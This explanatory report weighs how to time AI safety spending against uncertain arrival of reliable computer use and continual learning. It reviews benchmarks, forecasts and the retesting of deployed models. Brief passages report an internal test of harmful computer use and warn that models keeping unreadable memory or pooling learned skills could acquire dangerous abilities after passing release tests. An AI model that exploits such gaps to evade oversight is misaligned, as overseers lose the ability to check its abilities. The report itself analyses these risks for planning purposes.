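# Planning AI safety investments when key capabilities may arrive suddenly or stall for years

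## What is the planning problem, and who has to solve it?

AI safety investment is money, staff, computing power or political effort that people commit now to reduce later harm from artificial intelligence. It is hard to plan mostly because some abilities that AI systems have only in part would greatly change the risks if they became dependable, and nobody knows when that will happen. The two that matter most here are continual learning and reliable computer use. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a model's release, without losing earlier abilities. Reliable computer use means completing long tasks through ordinary software with so few errors that nobody needs to watch. Companies test a model before they release it, but a model that keeps learning afterwards will differ somewhat from the one they tested. A system that works unwatched can also do more damage before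 anyone notices.

Either ability might arrive within a few years or stay out of reach for a decade or more. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 slows or levels off because data or energy runs short, but equally plausible that it continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

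*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares the harms of preparing too little and too much for powerful AI. If it comes early and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it comes late, early spending will have drawn money away from present problems, and hasty rules may have favoured large firms over startups and discouraged research, a loss nobody can measure afterwards. The harms of excess caution are easy to underweight because they are more diffuse and less vivid than those of being unprepared.

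### Who decides

The decision falls to AI companies, to funders and to governments, and each has a typical safety investment.

For a company, the safety investment is an evaluation team, the staff who test new models for dangerous abilities. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of those policies specified when or how often the company would run such tests. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

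A funder might pay for a fellowship programme, such as the one run by MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers. Its autumn 2026 fellows received ten weeks of mentored research. MATS advertised a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or roughly $30,000 per fellow before housing, meals and travel. Ryan Kidd of MATS says 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety. Much of the programme's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Two older grants to MATS, listed on Open Philanthropy's site, totalled about $3.4 million. The fellowship is one of many things such a funder could support. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

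Governments need their own technical staff, since an official who cannot test a model must rely on the developer's account of what it can do. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has over 100 technical staff and tests leading systems before their public release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has an operating budget of $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The think tank estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its duties under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

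Sarma and colleagues point out that these decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because their aims, constraints and tolerance of risk differ. A company can move staff within weeks, but its rivals may not wait. A funder has more freedom to hold money back. A government can compel others, but only slowly. Bengio and colleagues observe that major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

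### The terms of the problem

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which risks, or the value of safety work, change sharply. Companies use the phrase in much the same sense. OpenAI's policy, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has a "High" threshold for models that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm. The company must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. Its "Critical" threshold is for models that open a new kind of route to such harm, and these require safeguards during development too.

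Real thresholds have blurred edges. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares them to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't name the step at which they entered it, but the idea of being "inside the cloud" was still useful when they planned their route and packed.

Early arrival means that AI systems cross the threshold within a few years, with little warning, and a stall means that they fail to cross it for many years. Other capabilities can still improve rapidly during a stall. For example, systems could keep getting better at mathematics and still be unable to learn on the job.

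Lead time is the time between paying for a safety measure and having it ready to use. It varies widely. A company may find an auditor in months, while Ord reckons that a book needs about five years to have real influence, including planning, writing, publishing delays and the year or more before enough people have read it. A planner must start a measure with a three-year lead time at least three years before the threshold is crossed.

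Spending is irreversible when the funder can't recover the money after changing plans. A company that buys chips for safety research can use them for other work, so that spending is partly reversible. A funder can't get a stipend back once the fellow has received it, although the fellow keeps the training. Waiting is also partly irreversible, because a government that postpones hiring can't recover the lost time, even though it still has the money.

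### Why planning for the average date fails

Suppose AI systems will cross a threshold in either 2 or 14 years, with equal odds. The average is 8 years, so a planner who insists on a single date will aim to have the safety measure ready in year 8, when the crossing certainly won't happen.

| Measure ready in | If the crossing comes in year 2 | If the crossing comes in year 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | On time | 12 years early |
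| Year 8 | 6 years late | 6 years early |
| Year 14 | 12 years late | On time |

Being late and being early are not equally bad, which weakens the case for year 8 as a compromise. Its worst miss is 6 years, while the other plans risk a miss of 12. Year 8 would be the right choice if the harm grew with the square of the miss and were the same in both directions, because its average squared miss is 36, compared with 72 for either of the others.

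Suppose the measure is worth 100 if it is ready by the crossing and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50. A planner who reasons from the average date expects 100, because a measure ready in year 8 is in time for a crossing in year 8. If T is the date of the crossing and f(T) is what the measure is then worth, the planner needs E[f(T)], the average of the values, but has calculated f(E[T]), the value at the average date.

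A measure ready in year 14 also has an expected value of 50, but the planner pays for it six years later than for the compromise. At 5 per cent interest, money left invested for those six years grows by about 34 per cent. On these assumptions, the compromise gives no more protection than the late plan and costs more. The expected value rises to 100 only if the measure is ready by year 2, which requires a lead time of two years or less.

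The assumption that late work is worth nothing is too harsh. If late work keeps some value, year 8 has an advantage over year 14, because it halves the unprotected period after an early crossing. That weakens the result, but it gives no reason to aim for the average date. A plan fixed on year 8 also ignores what the planner learns in year 2. If that year passes without a crossing, the planner knows that 12 years remain.

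*The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002) named this mistake and illustrated it with a statistician who drowns in a river that is three feet deep on average. One of its real cases is the Red River flood of 1997. The US Weather Service forecast a crest of 49 feet, and officials in Grand Forks, North Dakota, planned around that figure. The river rose above 50 feet and breached the dikes, and 50,000 people had to leave their homes. An extra foot of water does little harm below the top of a dike and a great deal above it. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, calculating from the average or most likely value gives the wrong answer whenever results change in steps or otherwise nonlinearly.

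Planning for the most likely date is no safer than planning for the average one. The Forethought essay takes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting advanced AI soon, and divides it by US presidential term. The current term gets 28 per cent of the probability, the next one 35 per cent, the one after that 13 per cent, and all later terms together 24 per cent. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65 per cent of the probability.

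### How safety spending differs from ordinary investment

Many businesses invest without knowing when demand will come. A factory that opens a year late loses a year's sales and then earns roughly what its owners expected, but a safety measure that is ready a year after the threshold may miss the period it was built for. Ord defines his threshold as the point at which AI brings dramatic changes to civilisation, because plans that come to fruition after that point are likely to be seriously disrupted.

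Slow projects still have value. Ord puts the chance of such AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that takes five years to write keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have if such AI were certain not to arrive first. If such AI were equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 14, the book would keep half.

A planner also cannot always speed up the work by spending more. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss), Ord lists "serial depth" among the reasons the timing of work matters. In some research, each step depends on the result of the one before, so even ten teams cannot begin the fifth step until somebody has finished the fourth. Sarma and colleagues note that research programmes also take years to mature and that building a supply of talent takes sustained effort. They concede that many of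 the preparations they recommend may not be ready on the shortest credible timelines, and they take this as a reason to start immediately and put quick actions first.

Many of the possible harms from AI fall on third parties, so a company that prevents them mostly benefits other people, and if it delays a release for more testing, it may lose customers to a less careful rival. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related problem within the industry. A provider sells access to one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a chatbot, and the firms bear the cost when the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice. The provider can make the model safer for all of them at once, but it recovers its spending only through the fees it negotiates. Suppose extra safety training costs the provider 10 and saves the firms 16, and fees return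 half of that saving. The provider would get back only 8, so it does not do the training, even though the total saving exceeds the cost.

Tsoy finds that a provider may underinvest in this way, but that competition generally leads the firms that buy access to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. The shortfall is probably larger for catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it owns, however much damage it does.

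The same problem is worse for safety research, because a laboratory pays for the work up front and its rivals can use the results for free once they are public. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats exploratory safety research as essentially a public good, and concludes that firms are probably undersupplying it and that public grants remain essential. Funders and governments therefore need to help pay for this research, even though companies have most of the models and much of the expertise.

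### Four families of answer

The simplest plan is to keep the money until the evidence shows which outcome is coming. Waiting avoids irreversible mistakes, but Ord objects that this particular uncertainty is unlikely to resolve until events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

A planner can invest in stages, paying for a small first step that keeps a larger one possible. For example, a government might hire a core of technical staff that it can later enlarge or disband. Economists use the term "real option" for the right to continue an investment without an obligation to do so, and they have formulas for its value.

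Others look for a robust strategy, a plan that does acceptably across all the outcomes considered, even if it is the best plan for none of them. Sarma and colleagues favour this approach. They recommend that governments build technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, which they judge valuable whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050.

The remaining answer is to bet, which means choosing a plan that does very well in one outcome and accepting that it will do poorly in the other. A funder who expected early arrival might fund only projects that finish within a year, while one who expected a stall might pay for doctorates. Ord distinguishes betting from hedging, by which he means leaning somewhat towards early arrival because the world is least prepared for it. He recommends that governments hedge more. He suspects that some people already working on AI safety are betting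 rather than hedging.

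## How far have computer use and continual learning come by late 2026?

In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, named continual learning and computer use as two bottlenecks on what AI could do. He set a test for each and gave the year by which he thought AI had an even chance of passing it. He gave 2028 for the computer-use test, in which an AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It has to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and submit the form. He gave 2032 for the continual-learning test, in which an AI learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would know Patel's preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

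Patel says he is not an AI researcher, but his forecasts are worth checking because both describe finished work that an employer would recognise. Others expected faster progress. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, had told him they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions.) A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied to the essay and roughly agreed about taxes. But they gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because they expected AI programmers to speed up the research.

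### Computer use on short tasks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of computer use, with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web programs. For each task, the agent receives an instruction and works on a virtual computer that begins in a chosen state. When the agent stops, a script checks the result, such as the contents of a saved file. Humans completed about 72 per cent of the tasks and the best model 12 per cent. In July 2025 the team released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty, and began running models itself under uniform settings.

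Scores then rose quickly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists the best general-purpose model at 43.9 per cent in July 2025, 62.9 per cent in October 2025 and 72.1 per cent in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0 per cent in August 2026. The first entry above the human figure, dated 11 December 2025, was a system built by the company Simular that made ten attempts at each task and selected one. With a single attempt, it scored 66.0 per cent.

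The leading models' scores are now close together. In developer-reported results collected by R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 85.4 per cent and the later Fable 5 scored 85.0. An agent from Intelligence Indeed that can also write code reached 90.2 per cent on the official leaderboard. OSWorld-Verified therefore has little room left to measure further progress. Beating the human score is also a modest standard for unsupervised work, since people failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

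### Computer use on long tasks

A person needs about two minutes for a typical OSWorld task, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can do a week of tax work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder benchmark that XLANG Lab and its collaborators published in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a PDF tutorial, read the right amount off messy receipts and look for evidence of the order in email and a bank account. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the records contain an inconsistency that the agent should raise with a simulated user. The task resembles Patel's tax test, though it is much shorter.

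Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the share of checkpoints the agent reached, and full completion is the share of tasks in which it reached all of them. Developers mostly advertise the partial score, which is much higher. The table gives both, using results collected by Steel.dev.

| System | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |
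| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on the offline tasks only | 72.6% | none listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | The benchmark's authors | 49.5% | 13.0% |

These rows are only roughly comparable. Snorkel AI and Simular helped to create the benchmark, an August release changed some tasks and the grading, and Anthropic made further changes for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score on the tasks that work without internet access, and *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same subset, reports that it contains 82 tasks. Astra's 72.6 per cent is almost identical to the human figure on the original OSWorld, but the two aren't comparable, because Astra's score includes partial credit on long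 tasks and the human figure measures full completion of short ones.

Newer models have not beaten the record. Steel.dev lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 70.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2 per cent, both partial scores on the offline tasks. It has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026.

Full completion is the measure that matters for unsupervised work, because an expense claim with 25 of 27 details right is still wrong, and someone has to find the two errors. Partial scores can rise while full completion falls. With more thinking time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its partial score on the benchmark from 33.9 to 41.5 per cent but finished slightly fewer tasks, 8.3 per cent instead of 9.3.

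The gap also bears on how suddenly reliable computer use might arrive. If an agent passes each of 27 checkpoints with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole task with probability p²⁷. That is 44 per cent at p = 0.97 and 90 per cent at p = 0.996, so an improvement of less than three percentage points per checkpoint would double the number of finished tasks. Real errors are not independent. Opus 4.8 reached about 55 per cent of checkpoints and finished a fifth of the tasks, but with independent errors it would have finished almost none. The arithmetic still shows why a small gain in an already high partial score can greatly increase the completion rate.

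According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents of June 2026 forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They seldom failed by clicking the wrong button, and they spent under 7 per cent of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. OpenAI describes Astra as better at keeping earlier requirements in view and at asking questions when the answer matters. It also reports that Astra scored 2.4 per cent on an internal test of harmful computer use, where lower is better, compared with 22.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the tasks in that test to provoke misbehaviour, so 2.4 per cent is not an everyday error rate, but it is still too high to leave an agent with access to a bank account unwatched.

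With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas and Bricken's forecast looks too early. The best published result is about two in five tasks completed, on work that takes a person an hour or two. Patel's forecast of 2028 could still prove right. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 but not dependable week-long work, and so far that is about right. His reasons for expecting slow progress in computer use, which were scarce training data and slow feedback on whether a task went well, have held up less well. The best full-completion rate rose from about 21 to 32 per cent within months, even excluding Anthropic's modified run.

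### Does practice make the models better?

Continual learning is harder to measure, because a model can do well on a new task simply because it was already good at it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running every system through a series of related problems twice, once keeping its experience from earlier problems and once starting each problem without it.

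The problems come from six domains: software engineering, radio-signal monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. Each series has a hidden pattern that the system can discover only by working through the problems. In the database series, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so a system that remembers the layout should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, and the system has to notice that part of what it learned is out of date.

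The main result is the normalised gain:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) ÷ (maximum score − score without memory)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent, because it improved by 15 of the 60 points available.

That is also about the best that any system managed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4 per cent through in-context learning, in which the researchers left the whole history in its context (the text a model can read while it works). Claude Opus 4.7, a larger and newer model, gained only 19.5 per cent with the same method, so a more capable model does not always learn more from experience. Dedicated memory systems, which extract or summarise what seems worth keeping, mostly did worse. One called ACE gained 8.6 per cent and cost $62.80 per run, twice as much as Sonnet with its full history.

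Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems built for memory, and their results mostly support this. In one exception, GPT-5.4 gained 20.2 per cent with a memory system called Mem0 and 20.1 per cent with the full history, which is no real difference. Results also varied a good deal around the average. Sonnet clearly learned in sales forecasting and signal monitoring but barely at all in poker, the software task or the disease studies. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

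The benchmark may overstate or understate progress in continual learning. Each series has only tens of problems, while Patel's editor has six months to learn. The researchers did not test any method that changes a model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its behaviour) or any model newer than Opus 4.7.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game obscure enough that they probably did not memorise it in training. A player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced human two to four hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has models play it repeatedly, lets them keep notes between games, and counts only the last games. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. The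 models could have used the uncounted games to experiment, but they mostly kept replaying the same deck of cards. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models not only wrote poor notes but also made poor use of good ones. A more detailed guide later helped more.

Within three months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026). The best human player had used the same card. Finding a trick like that is arguably a kind of learning, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broader skill.

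A high score can still reflect a model's initial ability rather than learning. To separate the two, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026) compares a model given ten playthroughs with the same model given only two, where it must score immediately. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October several leading models gained two or three objectives from the extra practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one setting.

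Models have started to learn from practice, at least in this game, though they seem to stop improving early. Epoch AI also tried 18 playthroughs but dropped them because the extra games had little effect. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, objected that the test probably understates what models can learn, and suggested making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI agreed that the test does not find the upper limit but declined the suggestion, because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure.

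### Do notes count as learning?

Douglas also forecast that continual learning would be solved in 2026. Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as continual learning. Some people think AI systems already have it in a practical form. A model can keep notes, read very long records of past work and load skill files, which are written instructions for a recurring kind of task. These methods don't change the model's weights, but they let each session build on the results of the last one.

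Patel rejected this in advance. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending the student away and writing instructions for the next student. No student will play well from reading the instructions, however good they become. He also complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which summarises a long session when its context fills up. It would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

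Developers have since worked on that complaint. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. On a test of retrieving the right item from texts of about half a million to a million tokens (words or parts of words), Astra scored 96.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8 per cent. Astra also learns quickly within a session. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions.

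Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's essay, took a position in between. He thought humans learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, AI systems can do this too, but they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. Both abilities are improving, and no separate ability is missing. The board-game results fit Greenblatt's account better than Patel's, since models went from achieving no objectives to achieving a few without any announced change in how they learn.

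Notes count as continual learning in principle, because they outlast the session and don't change the model's weights, but their results so far are modest. In Continual Learning Bench, models that kept their own notepad gained at most 18.2 per cent, less than Sonnet gained from its full history. In Epoch AI's board game, practice with notes added at most 5 of 21 objectives. On this evidence, a weak form of continual learning existed by early December 2026, but nobody had solved the problem. This fits Patel's expectation that companies would release a "broken early version" first, which he thought would give everyone plenty of warning.

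### The coding agents of December 2025

In December 2025, coding agents, which write, run and correct programs on their own, became useful enough for programmers to hand them substantial work, even though neither computer use nor continual learning had been solved. Computer use was improving, but no single-attempt result on OSWorld-Verified had yet reached the human score. There had been no visible breakthrough in continual learning, and in July 2026 Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still did not improve with practice.

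Programming turned out to need less of either ability than other office work does. A coding agent works mostly in text and can type commands, so it seldom has to navigate a screen. The code records most earlier decisions, and the agent can run the program to see whether a change worked. Patel had partly allowed for this, since he expected text summaries to be brittle outside software engineering. Greenblatt had gone further and argued that something other than learning on the job limited performance on most useful tasks. He wrote that agents failed at software tasks because they were bad at acting as agents or were confused.

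A planner who had tied a safety budget to the two bottlenecks would have had no reason to change it in December 2025, just as AI began to do a large share of the work in one of the occupations that matters most for AI development. The bottlenecks are guesses about which mechanism is missing, and a system can work around a missing mechanism. It is safer to define a threshold by what AI systems can finish without supervision, or what damage they could do, and to treat continual learning as one way of reaching it. Patel's own tests are of this kind, since an AI passes the first by filing correct tax returns, regardless of how it remembers the receipts.

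The bottlenecks still matter. AI may well need better learning before it can do jobs with fewer written records and slower feedback than programming. Continual learning would also change the risks in a way that better coding does not.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test done before release remains useful only if the model customers use has roughly the same abilities as the tested one. Epoch AI points out that learning on the job would weaken this assumption, because a model could acquire a dangerous ability after passing the test.

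Suppose a company releases a model only if it scores below 50 out of 100 on a test of some dangerous skill, and the model scores 42. If the model gains a quarter of the remaining points from experience in the months after release, as in the best result from Continual Learning Bench, its score rises by 0.25 × 58 = 14.5 points to 56.5, which is over the company's limit. No one has shown that dangerous skills improve at that rate, and the benchmark's tasks were harmless. But a company that wants to rely on its release test needs to estimate how fast such skills improve after release, and few tests are designed to measure this.

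A company could get an estimate by letting the model practise before the test, as Epoch AI does with its board game. This costs more, since ten playthroughs take about five times as much computing as two. A few days of practice also cannot replicate a year of use by thousands of customers, so the company would have to keep testing after release and budget for it permanently.

Companies already revise their safety assessments when a product changes. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) extended its safety report on Astra to cover dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. When an agent's memory grows a little every day, no single change prompts a new assessment, so someone has to set the dates for retesting in advance.

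The effect on safety work depends on the form that continual learning takes. If a model learns through notes, staff can read them, delete a bad one or restore last week's version, and the tested weights do not change. Retraining is harder to follow. The *AI 2027* co-author described a transition in which a company adds a round of training every week and eventually every day, partly on data from real work. Even at the weekly pace, the model tested in a month-long evaluation would be four versions old by the end. Greenblatt thought better learning might come from a memory that models keep in a form people cannot read, and he warned that this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

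Patel also raised the problem that copies of a model can pool what they learn, so an ability one copy picks up in one workplace could soon spread to all of them. Testing a sample of copies would miss what the untested copies are about to share, so the company would have to inspect the shared update before distributing it.

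## Is the uncertainty really two-peaked?

The best-known forecasters of advanced AI give its arrival date a probability distribution with a single peak in the near future and a long tail. A bimodal distribution has two separate peaks, as when AI systems will cross a threshold in either 2 or 14 years. Two peaks are convenient for a planner, who then has only two cases to prepare for, but the main argument for two outcomes also supports the forecasters' single peak and long tail.

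The hazard rate is the chance per year that AI systems cross the threshold, given that they have not crossed it yet. If this rate is high for a few years and then falls, early arrival and a stall are both likely, even though the distribution has only one peak.

### "This decade or bust"

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel summed up his forecast as "this decade or bust". The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year. Patel argued that this can't continue beyond about 2030, because chips and electricity will run short and training would take too large a share of the economy. He expects progress after that to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers will already have found the easy ones, so the yearly chance of human-level AI drops sharply. Patel admitted that "bust" exaggerates, since he meant only that the yearly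 chance would be lower. If AI takes the slower path, he thinks the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

Chip data mostly support the claim about computing power. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that sales of new capacity have grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

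Both rates are below fourfold, so a company that quadruples its largest training run every year needs a growing share of the world's AI chips. If the run uses 5 per cent of them today and capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, that share grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 each year and reaches 100 per cent in a little over six years. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it takes almost sixteen years.

The practical limit comes sooner, because companies also need chips to serve their customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, expects companies to reach this limit by about 2030. AI companies have grown partly by taking over chip and memory production that used to go into phones, games machines and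 computers, and by then there will be little left to take over. The number of chip-printing machines is growing by only 20 per cent a year.

Still, a sudden drop in 2030 is unlikely. Chip supply would keep growing, and companies are getting more out of each chip. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. These figures fit a gradual decline in the hazard rate over several years better than a sudden one.

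### Can AI research make up for slower chip growth?

Patel's claim about algorithms looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI now does much of the work of improving AI. The most direct evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

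The size of the effect is uncertain. Depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, progress is between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure.

If the estimate that progress has doubled in pace is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by far more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the arithmetic. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute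 three, which means improving three times as fast as before.

Finding better algorithms in turn takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

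Research on this scale makes early arrival more likely, but it also uses up the easy ideas faster. If researchers have ten times their former labour until 2030 and AI systems still haven't crossed the threshold, the remaining ideas will be harder than if humans had worked alone, and the supply of chips for testing them will be growing more slowly. Wiblin repeats a researcher's remark that some tasks that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now take an afternoon, yet the field has advanced at a roughly constant pace. So AI-assisted research could make "this decade or bust" more accurate, unless the AI researchers improve faster than the ideas get harder.

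For continual learning, the dispute is over whether a system that learns poorly can invent one that learns well. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that has occupied humans for most of a century. A Forethought article on data shortages, however, argues that AI could develop a better learning algorithm inside a data centre and then apply it elsewhere, because learning algorithms carry over well between fields. AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, and the design behind today's language models also works for sound and images.

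However, the same article concedes to Patel that a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too, because some algorithmic advances pay off only in larger training runs. Forethought thinks this could plausibly stop the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. METR's findings don't settle this, because they come from a period when compute was still growing fast.

### One peak and a long tail

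Ord's essay for Forethought argues that planners should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One of its examples is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. It has a similar shape, with a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years.

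Neither forecast has a second peak, and neither does Patel's. He called his timelines "very lognormal", which means the probability climbs quickly to one peak and then declines slowly. He also reproduced such a curve as roughly his own view.

In all three forecasts, the hazard rate eventually falls. Kokotajlo gave a 28 per cent chance that such AI would arrive during the current US presidential term. If the next term begins without it, the chance that it arrives during that term is 35 out of the remaining 72, or 49 per cent. If that term also passes, the chance for the following one is 13 out of 37, or 35 per cent. Ord's figures imply a hazard rate of about 4 per cent a year for the first five years, between 6 and 7 per cent until 2038, and then less than 2 per cent on average. So Patel and Ord agree about the shape but disagree about when the decline begins.

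Ord wrote before METR's assessment, and several forecasts have since moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their August forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed little. After METR published its findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November.

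They now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave a 27 per cent chance of reaching nearly the same threshold by a slightly later date.

The record of the past 18 months also favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over that period and found that superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These updates make the peak higher and earlier, but they don't add a second peak or remove the tail of later dates. In July, Wiblin considered fully automated AI research plausible in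 2028 but still saw a very real chance that the transition would last until the mid-2030s.

### Does disagreement between experts create two peaks?

Ten AI safety researchers answered a survey on continual learning in 2026, and one of them asked the organisers not to present the answers. Seven estimated the chance that AI agents that learn continually would be widespread within three years. Five of them put it below 50 per cent, including three who put it below 30. The answers spanned 70 percentage points on each of the three forecasting questions.

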